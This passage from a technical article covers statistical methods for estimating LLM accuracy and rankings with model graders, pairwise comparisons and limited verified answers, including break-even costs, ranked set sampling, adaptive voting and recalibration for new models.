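In both setups, the one-step estimate was closer to the full score for all five models except DeepSeek-V3.2. But the budgets were equal only in calls to the target model. The 11 comparisons also required 22 auxiliary solutions and 11 predictions from Gemini, making 45 calls per question instead of 12. The difference in cost may be smaller than that, because the auxiliary solutions were shorter than the target's answers and an evaluator could share them among several target models.

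The full score is also a poor standard for this test because it comes from a single run. If the variance within questions is 0.08, random variation between runs gives the score a standard error of about 2 points. Several of the gaps in the table are no larger than that.

Claude's results show the difficulty most clearly. Averaging 12 answers removes most of the luck, so its accuracy on these 50 questions was probably close to 77%. In theory, the one-step estimator should also average out to Claude's accuracy on these questions, but its estimate moved away from 77% and closer to the full score of 82.8%. Removing noise within questions cannot explain that. For the other four models, the one-step estimates moved from the single-answer score toward the 12-answer average, as they would if the correction worked, but with only five models, chance could easily produce that pattern. DeepSeek's drop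 from 94.0% to 83.2% is about twice the largest standard error that luck in answering could produce, so the two runs may have differed in some other way.

### Corrections on the full benchmarks

Dong and colleagues also applied the estimator to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. It lowered the score in 19 of 20 cases, by 1.2 points on average over all 20. A correction that averages to zero should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. One explanation is that the ten models judged the same auxiliary solutions, so one unlucky draw pushed nearly all the estimates down together. Another is that the first set of solutions differed systematically from the other ten, for example because it had a different length limit. In that case the correction would not average to zero, and the estimator would be biased.

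Across all 30 AIME problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the same ordinary score, 96.7%. The one-step estimate was higher for GPT-5.2, by 4.2 points in one setup and 1.8 in the other. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimator can detect differences the ordinary score misses, but the correction is too noisy to support that. For QwQ-32B-Preview, which got 30% of the problems right, the estimate was 24.6% with one pair of auxiliary models and 35.2% with the other.

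## Dividing a budget between comparisons and verified answers

Without an answer key, an evaluator who pays for comparisons has less money left to verify answers. Suppose the evaluator has 200 verified answers, and four comparisons per question give a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. By the variance formula for the combined estimate, adding 400 questions that have only comparisons gives the same precision as 240 verified answers, so the comparisons are worth 40 extra verifications. The 200 verified questions need comparisons too, which brings the total to 2,400 comparisons, or 60 for each verification they replace. If verifying an answer costs less than 60 comparisons, the evaluator should verify more answers instead.

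### Break-even prices

The price rises quickly as the evaluator adds more questions.

| Extra questions | Total comparisons | Worth in verified answers | Comparisons per verified answer gained | The same, counting only what this row adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,200 | 18 | 66 | 66 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 29 | 56 | 39 |
| 400 | 2,400 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 4,800 | 53 | 91 | 190 |
| 5,000 | 20,800 | 63 | 330 | 1,500 |

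Comparisons on 5,000 extra questions save money only if a verified answer costs more than about 330 comparisons. Most of the money spent on these comparisons goes to the last 4,000 questions, which add the equivalent of 11 verified answers.

Small purchases are also inefficient, because the 200 verified questions need 800 comparisons before the first extra question can contribute anything. The average price is lowest at about 230 extra questions, where it is 56 comparisons per verified answer. In general, with k comparisons per question, the lowest break-even price is

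k(1 + √(1 − ρ²))² / ρ².

The number of verified answers cancels out, so this price is the same for small and large evaluations. It depends heavily on the correlation. For k = 4:

| Correlation ρ | Lowest break-even price of a verified answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 comparisons |
| 0.3 | 170 comparisons |
| 0.5 | 56 comparisons |
| 0.7 | 24 comparisons |
| 0.9 | 10 comparisons |

Collecting more model ratings also helps more when they are a better proxy for human scores. Kim calculates how many human reviews a study with model ratings needs to match the precision of 100 human reviews alone. When the ratings explain 10% of the variance in the human scores, doubling the number of rated items from 200 to 400 lowers the requirement from 95 reviews to 92. When they explain 80%, the same doubling lowers it from 33 to 25.

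Once verification costs more than the break-even price, the evaluator has to decide how many questions to use. Let v be the cost of verifying an answer and q the cost of all the comparisons for one question. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of questions with comparisons, divided by the number of verified answers, is

ρ/√(1 − ρ²) × √(v/q).

In the medical plan, a specialist's check costs $50, and the comparisons cost about 16 cents per question, including the opponents' answers. With a correlation of 0.4, comparisons are worth buying if a check costs more than about $3.70, and $50 is well above that. The best split is to compare about eight questions for each one the specialist checks, close to the ten in the plan. This gives a variance 12% lower than spending the whole budget on the specialist. At this correlation, even free comparisons would lower the variance by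 only 16%.

The same trade-off determines how many comparisons to buy per question. Suppose that one comparison has a correlation of 0.28 with correctness, and that two comparisons of the same answer have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. If a verified answer costs as much as 3,300 comparisons, roughly as in the medical plan, buying eight comparisons per question lowers the variance by 22% relative to buying none on the same budget, while buying one lowers it by 7%. If a verified answer costs only as much as 100 comparisons, buying one to four per question lowers the variance by about 3%, and buying eight raises it slightly.

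### A plateau in search results

Evaluators can easily overspend, as one real evaluation shows. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured the quality of a shopping search engine by the share of its top four results that were relevant. People labeled the results for 30 queries, and a model judged the results for 60,000 more. The model rated each result separately instead of comparing results, but the estimator is the same as for comparisons.

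With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points. The improvement leveled off at about 100 judged queries per labeled one, so 3,000 queries reduced the error nearly as much as 60,000. Most of the gain probably required far fewer. Under the variance formula, a standard error of 3.50 with 60,000 queries implies one of about 3.60 with 300.

The judging costs show what the extra queries were worth:

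| Judge | Standard error | Cost of judging 60,000 queries | Worth in labeled queries | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 points | $946 | 18 | $51 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 points | $79 | 10 | $8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the standard errors. If the cost is proportional to the number of queries, stopping at 3,000 would have lowered the cost per labeled query gained to about $2.60 with Sonnet and $0.40 with Haiku.

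Even that may not have saved money. In a separate test on a live search system, Divekar collected 100 human labels in two hours. At that speed, an expert could label 18 more queries in about 20 minutes, for far less than $946. Model judgments save much more when each label takes a specialist a day.

### Verifying more answers where comparisons are weak

An evaluator can also save money by choosing which answers to verify. If comparisons predict correctness well for calculations and badly for proofs, it makes sense to verify a larger share of the proofs and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. When correctness varies equally in both groups, the share verified in each group should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), with ρ measured within that group.

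Kim works through a case with 1,000 items in two equal groups. The model's ratings explain 80% of the variance in human scores in one group and 30% in the other, and the study needs the precision of 200 human reviews. The design with the fewest reviews uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Reviewing 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second also reaches the target, but takes 195 reviews.

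The second design is a poor baseline, since nobody would deliberately concentrate on the items that the model already rates well. Reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 101 reviews, so the best design saves only seven. Kim also compared the best design with equal shares and found savings of up to 12.9% when the ratings explained 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, but barely 2% when they explained 60% and 30%. For most evaluators, a simple random sample is probably good enough.

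### Ranked set sampling

Evaluators can also use comparisons to choose which individual answers to verify, with a method from agriculture. *A method for unbiased selective sampling, using ranked sets* (McIntyre, 1952) proposed the method for estimating pasture yields, because ranking a few plots against each other was quicker than measuring one. It involves drawing several random sets of plots, ranking each set by yield, and measuring the highest-ranked plot in the first set, the second highest in the second, and so on down to the lowest in the last. The method, later called *ranked set sampling*, spread to other environmental work. It is useful there because finding places to sample is relatively simple, while laboratory analysis is usually the most expensive step, according to guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1995).

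The simplest version for a model's accuracy uses pairs of its answers to *different* questions:

1. Draw 400 questions at random and pair them at random.
2. For each pair, have a grader judge which of the target's two answers is more likely to be correct.
3. In 100 randomly chosen pairs, verify the preferred answer. In the other 100, verify the answer that the grader did not prefer.
4. Calculate the fraction correct in each group and average the two fractions.

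Suppose the model's true accuracy θ is 0.6 and the grader picks the correct answer in 87.5% of the pairs that contain exactly one. Both answers are correct in 36% of pairs, and exactly one is correct in 48%. The preferred answer is therefore correct with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.875 = 0.78, and the other with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.42. The average of these two probabilities is 0.60, which equals θ.

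The average would be right for any grader, because each answer in a pair has an even chance of being the one the evaluator verifies. A grader that likes long answers will put more of them among the preferred answers, but that leaves more short ones among the rejected answers. If the grader guesses, both groups are ordinary random samples. Verifying only the preferred answers would give an incorrect estimate of 78%.

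The gain in precision comes from making sure that the sample contains equal numbers of promising and unpromising answers, instead of leaving the balance to chance. The variance falls by a share of

θ(1 − θ)(2a − 1)²,

which is 13.5% here. With 200 verified answers, the standard error drops from 3.46 to 3.22 points, as if the evaluator had verified 231. The design uses one comparison per pair, so 200 comparisons replace 31 verifications, and the break-even price is about 6.4 comparisons per verified answer.

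This is much cheaper than using the same comparisons as an ordinary proxy. Winning such a comparison has a squared correlation of 0.135 with correctness, so by the earlier formula, the proxy method breaks even only when a verified answer costs about 28 times as much as a comparison. The proxy method also has to estimate the average win rate from extra questions. This is unnecessary when the evaluator pairs questions at random, because the average win rate is then exactly one half.

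However, pairs can reduce the variance by at most 25%, even with a perfect grader, and the reduction shrinks quickly as the grader gets worse. At a = 0.70, the variance falls by less than 4%, and the break-even price of a verified answer rises to 25 comparisons. A grader may be less accurate on answers to different questions, since it can't look for the line where two solutions diverge. But it can also consider which question looks easier, which doesn't help when both answers are to the same question.

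An evaluator who has already verified a random sample can still get nearly the same benefit. The grader compares each verified answer with an unverified answer to another randomly chosen question. The evaluator then calculates the fraction correct among the verified answers that won and among those that lost, and averages the two fractions. Statisticians call this method judgment post-stratification.

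### Imperfect rankings and larger sets

The statistical literature supports using this design with fallible judges. Jafari Jozani and Ahmadi (2013), in *On Uncertainty and Information Properties Of Ranked Set Samples*, describe ranking errors by the probability that the item in each true position ends up in each judged position. Each item gets exactly one judged position and each judged position gets exactly one item, so these probabilities sum to one over either set of positions. Averaging the distributions of items across judged positions therefore recovers the population distribution, whatever the errors. By the paper's information measures, ranked set sampling with an imperfect ranking is never worse than simple random sampling, and with a random ranking it is equivalent.

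That paper deals with continuous measurements such as weight, while accuracy is a proportion. *Inference on a Distribution Function from Ranked Set Samples* (2013) covers proportions, because a distribution function gives the share of a population at or below each value. In its model of imperfect ranking, the judge ranks items by their true value plus random noise. Averaging the proportions found at each judged rank still gives an unbiased estimate, both for ranked sets and for judgment post-stratification. *Sensitive proportion in ranked set sampling* also uses ranked sets to estimate proportions, in surveys about attributes that people tend to hide, such as drug addiction.

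Larger sets can give larger gains. McIntyre found that for typical single-peaked distributions, sets of n items make the sample slightly less than (n + 1)/2 times as efficient as a random one. That would be almost 1.5 times for pairs, but for estimating accuracy the figure is at most 1.33, because many pairs contain two correct or two wrong answers, and ranking those doesn't help. With θ = 0.6 and a perfect grader, going from pairs to sets of three raises the variance reduction from 24% to 36%, but ranking three answers can take three comparisons.

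A full ranking may also be too hard for the grader. Hatefi and Jafari Jozani (2015), in *Information content of partially rank-ordered set samples*, warn that forcing judges to give every item its own rank can increase their errors and make some statistical methods invalid. They study a design in which judges only sort items into groups. For example, a grader could split six answers into the three most and three least likely to be correct, and the evaluator would verify one at random from the appropriate group. If the grader made no mistakes, this would lower the variance by 44% at θ = 0.6. The reduction would be smaller with real graders, who would also have to read six answers for each one the evaluator verifies.

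### Preference-Calibrated Active Learning

The designs so far require the evaluator to set the split by hand. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong and colleagues propose a method called Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), which learns the split from data. It starts with a large pool of items, each with some known features and two free predictions from AI models. For any item, the evaluator can

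- buy nothing,
- buy a preference, which shows which prediction is closer to the truth, for a price of 1, or
- buy the truth, which comes with the preference, for a price of r.

The method starts with a batch of items whose true labels the evaluator already has. It uses this batch to estimate how the variance of the final result depends on the probability of choosing each option, then finds the probabilities that give the lowest variance within the budget. These probabilities can be the same for every item or depend on each item's features and predictions. The method then randomly assigns each item to an option with those probabilities and weights each true label by the inverse of its probability of selection. Dong and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the result is essentially never less precise than spending the whole budget on true labels chosen uniformly at random, even if the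 models predict the missing labels poorly.

When the same probabilities apply to every item, they also give a condition for when preferences are worth buying:

r > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃).

For accuracy, e₁ is the variance of correctness, e₂ is the part explained by preferences and free information together, and e₃ is the part explained by free information alone. If free information explains nothing and preferences explain a quarter of the variance, buying some preferences is worthwhile whenever r exceeds 4. If free information explains 10% and the two together still explain a quarter, preferences add only 15%, and the threshold rises to 0.90/0.15 = 6.

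A threshold of 4 is surprisingly low, given that the earlier formula put the break-even price at about 14 comparisons for the same correlation of 0.5 and one comparison per question. The difference comes from assuming that the true value fully determines the preference. Under that assumption, an evaluator who knows the true value can tell which prediction is closer and doesn't need to buy a preference for that item.

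A real grader sometimes prefers a wrong answer to a correct one, so knowing which answer is correct isn't enough to infer the grader's choice. Assuming that it is enough means assuming a grader with a pairwise accuracy of 1 and a fixed rule for ties. An evaluator with a fallible grader has to collect comparisons for the verified answers too, and the comparisons will explain less of the variance. The general approach should still work if the evaluator does this, but the threshold of 4 would not apply.

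The main experiment relies on the same assumption. Dong and colleagues estimated how politeness relates to hedging, the use of phrases such as "maybe" and "I think", in 5,512 requests posted on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Each request had a politeness score averaged from five human raters, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 also predicted the scores. In 100 repetitions, PCAL gave the shortest confidence intervals, especially when its probabilities depended on each request, and the intervals contained the reference value about as often as they should.

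But Dong and colleagues didn't collect preferences from graders. They constructed them from the human scores, marking whichever model's prediction was closer to the score as preferred. The results therefore show how much error-free preferences can help with a regression on politeness scores, but they are weak evidence about how much a biased grader's comparisons would help estimate accuracy.

The first stage also needs many labels. It used 1,000 labeled requests to set the probabilities, and the final estimate does not reuse them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes information. An evaluator who can verify only 100 or 200 answers should probably use the simpler formulas above, with a correlation estimated from a small pilot.

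### Choosing the next comparison from earlier results

PCAL sets its probabilities once, but platforms that rank models often keep adjusting theirs, for example to get more votes on models with similar scores. Using votes efficiently matters because rankings can be very uncertain. In October 2026, the data on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were consistent with the top model being anywhere from 1st to 29th.

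Adjusting the sampling can distort the result unless the evaluator corrects for it. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally important prompts. People prefer one model 90% of the time on the first prompt and 60% on the second, so its true win rate is 75%. If the evaluator collects 80% of the votes on the first prompt, the raw win rate will be 84%. The evaluator can bring it back to 75% by weighting each vote by the inverse of its prompt's chance of selection, as with verified answers.

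Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, and ask people about those prompts more often. Stopping as soon as one model seems to be ahead would normally produce too many false winners, so their method decides when to stop by treating the evidence like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that model A is at least as good as model B. If the claim is true, the bets make no money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every vote and declare B the winner once the winnings reach $20. Bad predictions increase the number of votes needed, but they don't raise this error rate. The method produced good rankings with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget.

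Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) add this kind of weighting to the combined estimator in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, treating human votes as the truth and a model judge's predictions as the proxy. They tested the resulting method, PP-Rank, on responses from ten models, using a reward model in place of human voters. For each of four rules for choosing pairs, they measured how often 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two models contained the true value. The table shows the result for the worst of the 45 pairs.

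| Rule for choosing pairs | Votes only, unweighted | PPI++ | Votes only, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the current top five | 40% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Mostly models with close scores | 50% | 0% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| A version of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 17% | 88% | 88% |

PPI++, which assumes random sampling, failed completely under the first two rules. It did well under Arena's 2024 rule only because that rule samples pairs almost evenly. PP-Rank's intervals were about as reliable as those from weighted votes alone, and its squared errors were 30–36% smaller.

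With the right weights, adaptive sampling is useful. In a separate test with 10,000 votes, sampling all pairs evenly correctly established which model was best in 38% of trials. Concentrating on pairs that included a plausible winner raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

### Why some human sampling must continue

Sargent and colleagues proved that if a platform phases out human votes on a pair once the judge seems reliable, so that the chance of asking for one falls toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, where four times as much data halves the error. The estimate may still converge, but more slowly, because people disagree and even an excellent judge cannot predict every vote.

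Even if a judge predicted correctness perfectly, an evaluator would need verified answers to know that, and would have to keep verifying answers to know that the judge was still perfect.

A good judge lets the evaluator sample expensive comparisons less often. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models with prices between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens. They reduced random sampling as far as they could without making the estimates less precise. The savings are in the cost of running the models.

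| Correlation between the judge's predictions and the true preference probabilities | Saving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

As with the break-even prices, most of the value disappears well before the judge becomes useless.

### Selecting the best few

When evaluators only need to find the best few models or answers, the best mix of judgments changes as they spend the budget. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine comparisons with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single items. At each step, their method picks the rating or comparison that most reduces the expected loss from choosing the wrong items, per dollar spent, and it concentrates on items near the cutoff. In simulations, it spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings to find the plausible candidates, then gradually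 switched to comparisons to separate the close ones.

The simulated evaluators were right 75% of the time on ratings and 85% on comparisons. The main measure was the shortfall in quality between the selected items and the true best. When a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating, using only comparisons did about as well as the mixture. When it used three times as much, the shortfall grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture, which could switch to ratings. Using only ratings gave a shortfall 1.3 to 16 times that of the mixture.

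An early version of the method chose ratings too often. Ratings show how good the items are on average, which comparisons can't, and the method used part of its budget to learn that average even though it doesn't affect which items are best. Goldberger and Rudi changed the objective so that it no longer rewards this information. An evaluator who wants to know a model's accuracy should not make the same change, because that average is what they are trying to measure.

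## Reusing a calibration for new models or new questions

Keeping a grader's bias out of the estimate requires verified answers from the model being evaluated. In the medical plan, that means paying the specialist another $5,000 for each new model. The alternative is to pay once to measure how often the grader errs, then use those error rates to correct its judgments of every later model. The corrected estimate is right if the grader errs at the same rates on the new answers. If the rates differ, it can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

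### Correcting single-answer grades

The standard correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. As before, a grader that accepts a share q₁ of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones (its specificity) accepts p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) of all answers. Solving for accuracy gives

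θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The denominator is *Youden's J*, which Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones.

Suppose an evaluator checks an old model's answers and finds q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so J = 0.6. The grader then accepts 78% of a new model's answers. The corrected estimate of the new model's accuracy is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 80%, which doesn't depend on the old model's accuracy.

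The combined estimator, C̄_n + λ(P̄_N − P̄_n), is harder to reuse for a new model. If the old model was right 40% of the time, the best λ for it was 0.58, and the grader accepted 54% of its answers and 78% of the new model's, then the formula estimates the new model's accuracy as 0.40 + 0.58 × (0.78 − 0.54) = 54%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes.

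James Fiedler states the condition for this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*: the grader's verdict may depend only on whether the answer is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. Fiedler also shows that reuse forces λ to equal 1/J, which turns the combined estimator into the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, 1/J is 1.67, so the estimate is 0.40 + 1.67 × 0.24, which is again 80%.

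Even when the condition holds, old verified answers give much less precision than new ones. Suppose the new model is about as accurate as the old one, and the grader marks an unlimited number of the new model's answers. Then m old verified answers give the same precision as mρ²/(1 − ρ²) new verified answers used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and correctness. With ρ = 0.5, 200 old verified answers give the same precision as 67 new ones used alone, while 200 new ones used in the combined estimator give the same precision as 267 used alone.

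An evaluator who has fresh verified answers therefore has no reason to use Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that it is less precise than the combined estimator for any imperfect grader, even when the combined estimator's λ is fixed at 1. In their simulations with q₁ = q₀ = 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the combined estimator's with the best λ. They also estimated win rates from human votes on Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 points wide with the best λ, but 76–96 points with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 100%. These experiments did not test reuse, because the calibration votes always came from the same pool as the rest.

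### Correcting win rates

For comparisons, the counterpart is the win-rate formula turned around. If the grader has no tilt on ties and is equally accurate whichever model is right,

θ_A − θ_B = (W − 1/2) / (a − 1/2).

In the running example, a win rate of 0.535 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.85 give 0.035/0.35, or 10 points. Doubling the numerator and denominator shows the link to the previous formula, because the denominator becomes 2a − 1, which is Youden's J for discriminative pairs.

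The division also multiplies any error in the win rate, by 2.9 when a = 0.85 and by 6.7 when a = 0.65. The table shows what an evaluator would conclude by assuming a = 0.85 and b = 0.50 when the true gap is 10 points and 60% of the pairs are non-discriminative.

| How the grader actually treats the new pair | Win rate | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 53.5% | 10 points |
| b = 0.53 | 55.3% | 15 points |
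| b = 0.47 | 51.7% | 5 points |
| a = 0.75 | 52.5% | 7 points |
| a = 0.80 when only A is right, 0.90 when only B is right | 51.5% | 4 points |

A three-point change in b causes more error in the estimate than a ten-point drop in a. Reusing b is also riskier than reusing a, because b depends on the pair of models as well as the grader, so the evaluator has to estimate it again for each new model. Reusing only a, without a new estimate of b, means assuming that b is exactly 0.5.

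Measuring b well enough to subtract its effect, (b − 1/2)t, takes a lot of data. Of 100 random pairs with both answers verified, about 60 would be non-discriminative, enough to estimate b to within 13 points. That uncertainty alone makes the corrected gap uncertain by 22 points either way. Counting how often each model was right on the same 100 pairs would give the gap to within 12 points.

### Successive versions of a model

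Developers are most tempted to reuse a calibration when they release a slightly better version of a model whose answers they have already checked. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, explains that the correction is also most likely to do harm in this case. Let D be the true gap in accuracy, and let δ be the part of the measured gap that arises because the grader's error rates differ between the versions. The gap in the grader's acceptance rates is then JD + δ. The correction divides this gap by J, which gives D + δ/J.

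Suppose J = 0.5 and δ is 3 points. If the new version is 30 points better, the grader shows a gap of 18 and the correction gives 36, which reduces the error from 12 points to 6. If the new version is only 2 points better, the grader shows a gap of 4 and the correction gives 8, which increases the error from 2 points to 6.

Li measured this on 20 pairs of successive configurations of a coding agent. Three model graders judged the agent's solutions to 250 software issues, and the issues' tests served as ground truth. Calibrating on the older configuration raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Changes in the grader's behavior account for only part of this increase, because the correction also magnifies the sampling noise in the estimated error rates.

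However, the more capable an agent was, the more of its failed solutions the graders accepted. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. If better models' mistakes are harder to spot, a calibration from an older model will tend to overrate a newer one.

Graders can also react to habits that don't affect whether a task succeeds. In a test with two customer-service agents, one grader reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit of this kind.

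### A confident result with the wrong sign

Fiedler studied the same problem for unrelated models. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the new model differ from the calibrated values by Δq₁ and Δq₀, the corrected accuracy is off by

[θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J,

where J is the calibrated value. Fiedler simulated two models five points apart in accuracy. With J differing by only 0.05 between them, intervals from a shared calibration missed the true gap too often even when J was moderate. In another simulation, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.3 higher for the other. At the largest difference, the correction had a larger bias than the raw grades, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

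In the real example, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, treating Qwen as an existing model with verified answers and Gemma 3 as a new model with none. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer. On biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of this difference, with 95% intervals.

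| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Combined estimator, same number of labels as the shared calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

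With Mistral Large as the grader, the shared calibration estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4%, when it was 76.6%. The grader accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and the correction counted the extra rejections as wrong answers. Both graders accepted 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, which suggests that the cause was in the answers. The reasoning in some of them may have made little sense once the final letter was removed.

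The combined estimator correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, probably because of chance in the random split. Judging from the published error rates, Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on the one-third of questions set aside for calibration, and with graders this weak the estimate relies mostly on those questions. Both graders used the same split, so their overestimates are not independent.

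Raw grades can also look accurate by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's grades showed Gemma 3 leading Qwen by 2.5 percentage points, almost exactly the true 2.6. But the same grades put both models' accuracy at about 70%, when it was 33% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen.

These were weak graders, with J between 0.09 and 0.67 across the four subjects tested. The best grader in the earlier JudgeBench results had a pairwise accuracy of 93.5%, equivalent to a J of 0.87, which would magnify errors very little. But J is likely to be lower on hard questions.

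### New questions

A calibration can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the grader and both models stay the same. The earlier grader has a pairwise accuracy of 0.95 on calculations and 0.55 on proofs, so a calibration set with equal numbers of discriminative pairs of each kind gives a = 0.75. If model A leads by 10 points on both kinds of question, the formula gives a lead of about 5 points on a new test where four-fifths of the questions are proofs, and about 15 points where four-fifths are calculations.

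The remedy is to estimate *a* separately for each kind of question and weight each value by that kind's share of the new test. This works only for kinds that the calibration set includes. For other kinds, the data can at best narrow the answer to a range, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier statistical work.

### Anchoring scores to known values

Evaluators can also include models whose accuracy is already known. Suppose they have verified that A is right 70% of the time and B 60%, and A wins 53.5% of its comparisons with B. A 10-point difference in accuracy then corresponds to a win rate 3.5 points above 50%. If a new model wins 52.1% of its comparisons with B on the same questions, its estimated accuracy is 60 + 6 = 66%. B's accuracy provides the baseline for this estimate, and the comparison between A and B shows how to convert win rates into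 accuracy differences, so the evaluator doesn't have to measure a.

The new model's win rate against A can be used as a check, since it should be about 48.6%. But this check won't detect the grader's preference for the new model's style if that preference is equally strong against both anchors. If the new model won 53% of its ties with each anchor, both win rates would rise by 1.8 points, and both would give an accuracy estimate of 71%.

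Published anchoring methods mostly use something other than correctness as the anchor. In a study of paintings, Zhao and colleagues tested a Bradley–Terry model with ties and a penalty for moving certain paintings' scores away from experts' ratings. The resulting scale reflects expert opinion, but an evaluator could replace those paintings with models of verified accuracy.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the order from human comparisons and the scale from a predictive model. The method first combines the comparisons into one ranking, giving reliable judges more weight. It then changes the predictive model's scores as little as possible to fit that ranking, by averaging neighbors that are out of order. If the scores in ranked order are 40, 55, 50 and 70, they become 40, 52.5, 52.5 and 70.

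When the ranking is right, the method provably brings any out-of-order scores closer to the truth. It does not correct the overall level, so scores that are all ten points too high but in the right order stay the same. In a test on the reading difficulty of 490 documents, the method cut the predictive model's mean squared error from 29.0 to about 8. Scores from the human comparisons alone did nearly as well, at 7.8 to 9.0, so the predictive model's scale added little by that measure.

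Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, deal directly with a new model that no person has voted on. Their method, ANCHOR, fits Bradley–Terry strengths s to past human votes, then models each grader's choices as

P(grader prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−[c(s_i − s_j) + h(x_i) − h(x_j)]).

Here c is how strongly the grader responds to differences people care about, and h is its bias toward measured features x of an answer, such as length. With c and h fixed from past data, the new model's comparisons determine its strength. The h terms are meant to predict the new model's tilt from its answers instead of assuming it is zero.

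In a test on Chatbot Arena data, the researchers treated each of 20 models in turn as new. ANCHOR placed them an average of 0.55 positions from their human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. Its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, although the human scores were also uncertain. Extra comparisons from graders cannot remove the uncertainty from a limited number of human votes. The method assumes that c and h are the same for the new model, that its answers resemble ones the grader has already judged, and that no unmeasured feature matters. In simulations, leaving out a preference for long answers moved new models to the wrong rank.

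| Method | Source of the scale | What must stay constant | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | An earlier model's verified answers | q₁ and q₀ | Correctness |
| Inverted win rate | Earlier verified pairs | a, with b = 0.5 for every new pair | Correctness |
| Models of known accuracy | Their verified accuracies | The same, on the same kinds of question | Correctness |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ratings of some items | The link between comparisons and ratings | Expert opinion |
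| Xie and colleagues | A predictive model's scores | The predictive model's scale | Whatever its scores measure |
| Zhou and colleagues | Past human votes | Each grader's c and h | Human preference |

### Checks before reuse

Recalibrating is easier for a new grader than for a new target model. The evaluator can measure a new grader's error rates by running it on the old verified answers, without verifying any more. With a new target model, the old answers give no evidence of how the grader will treat the new ones. Some teams regularly re-score a fixed set of labeled answers. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the grader, but not whether the grader misjudges the new model.

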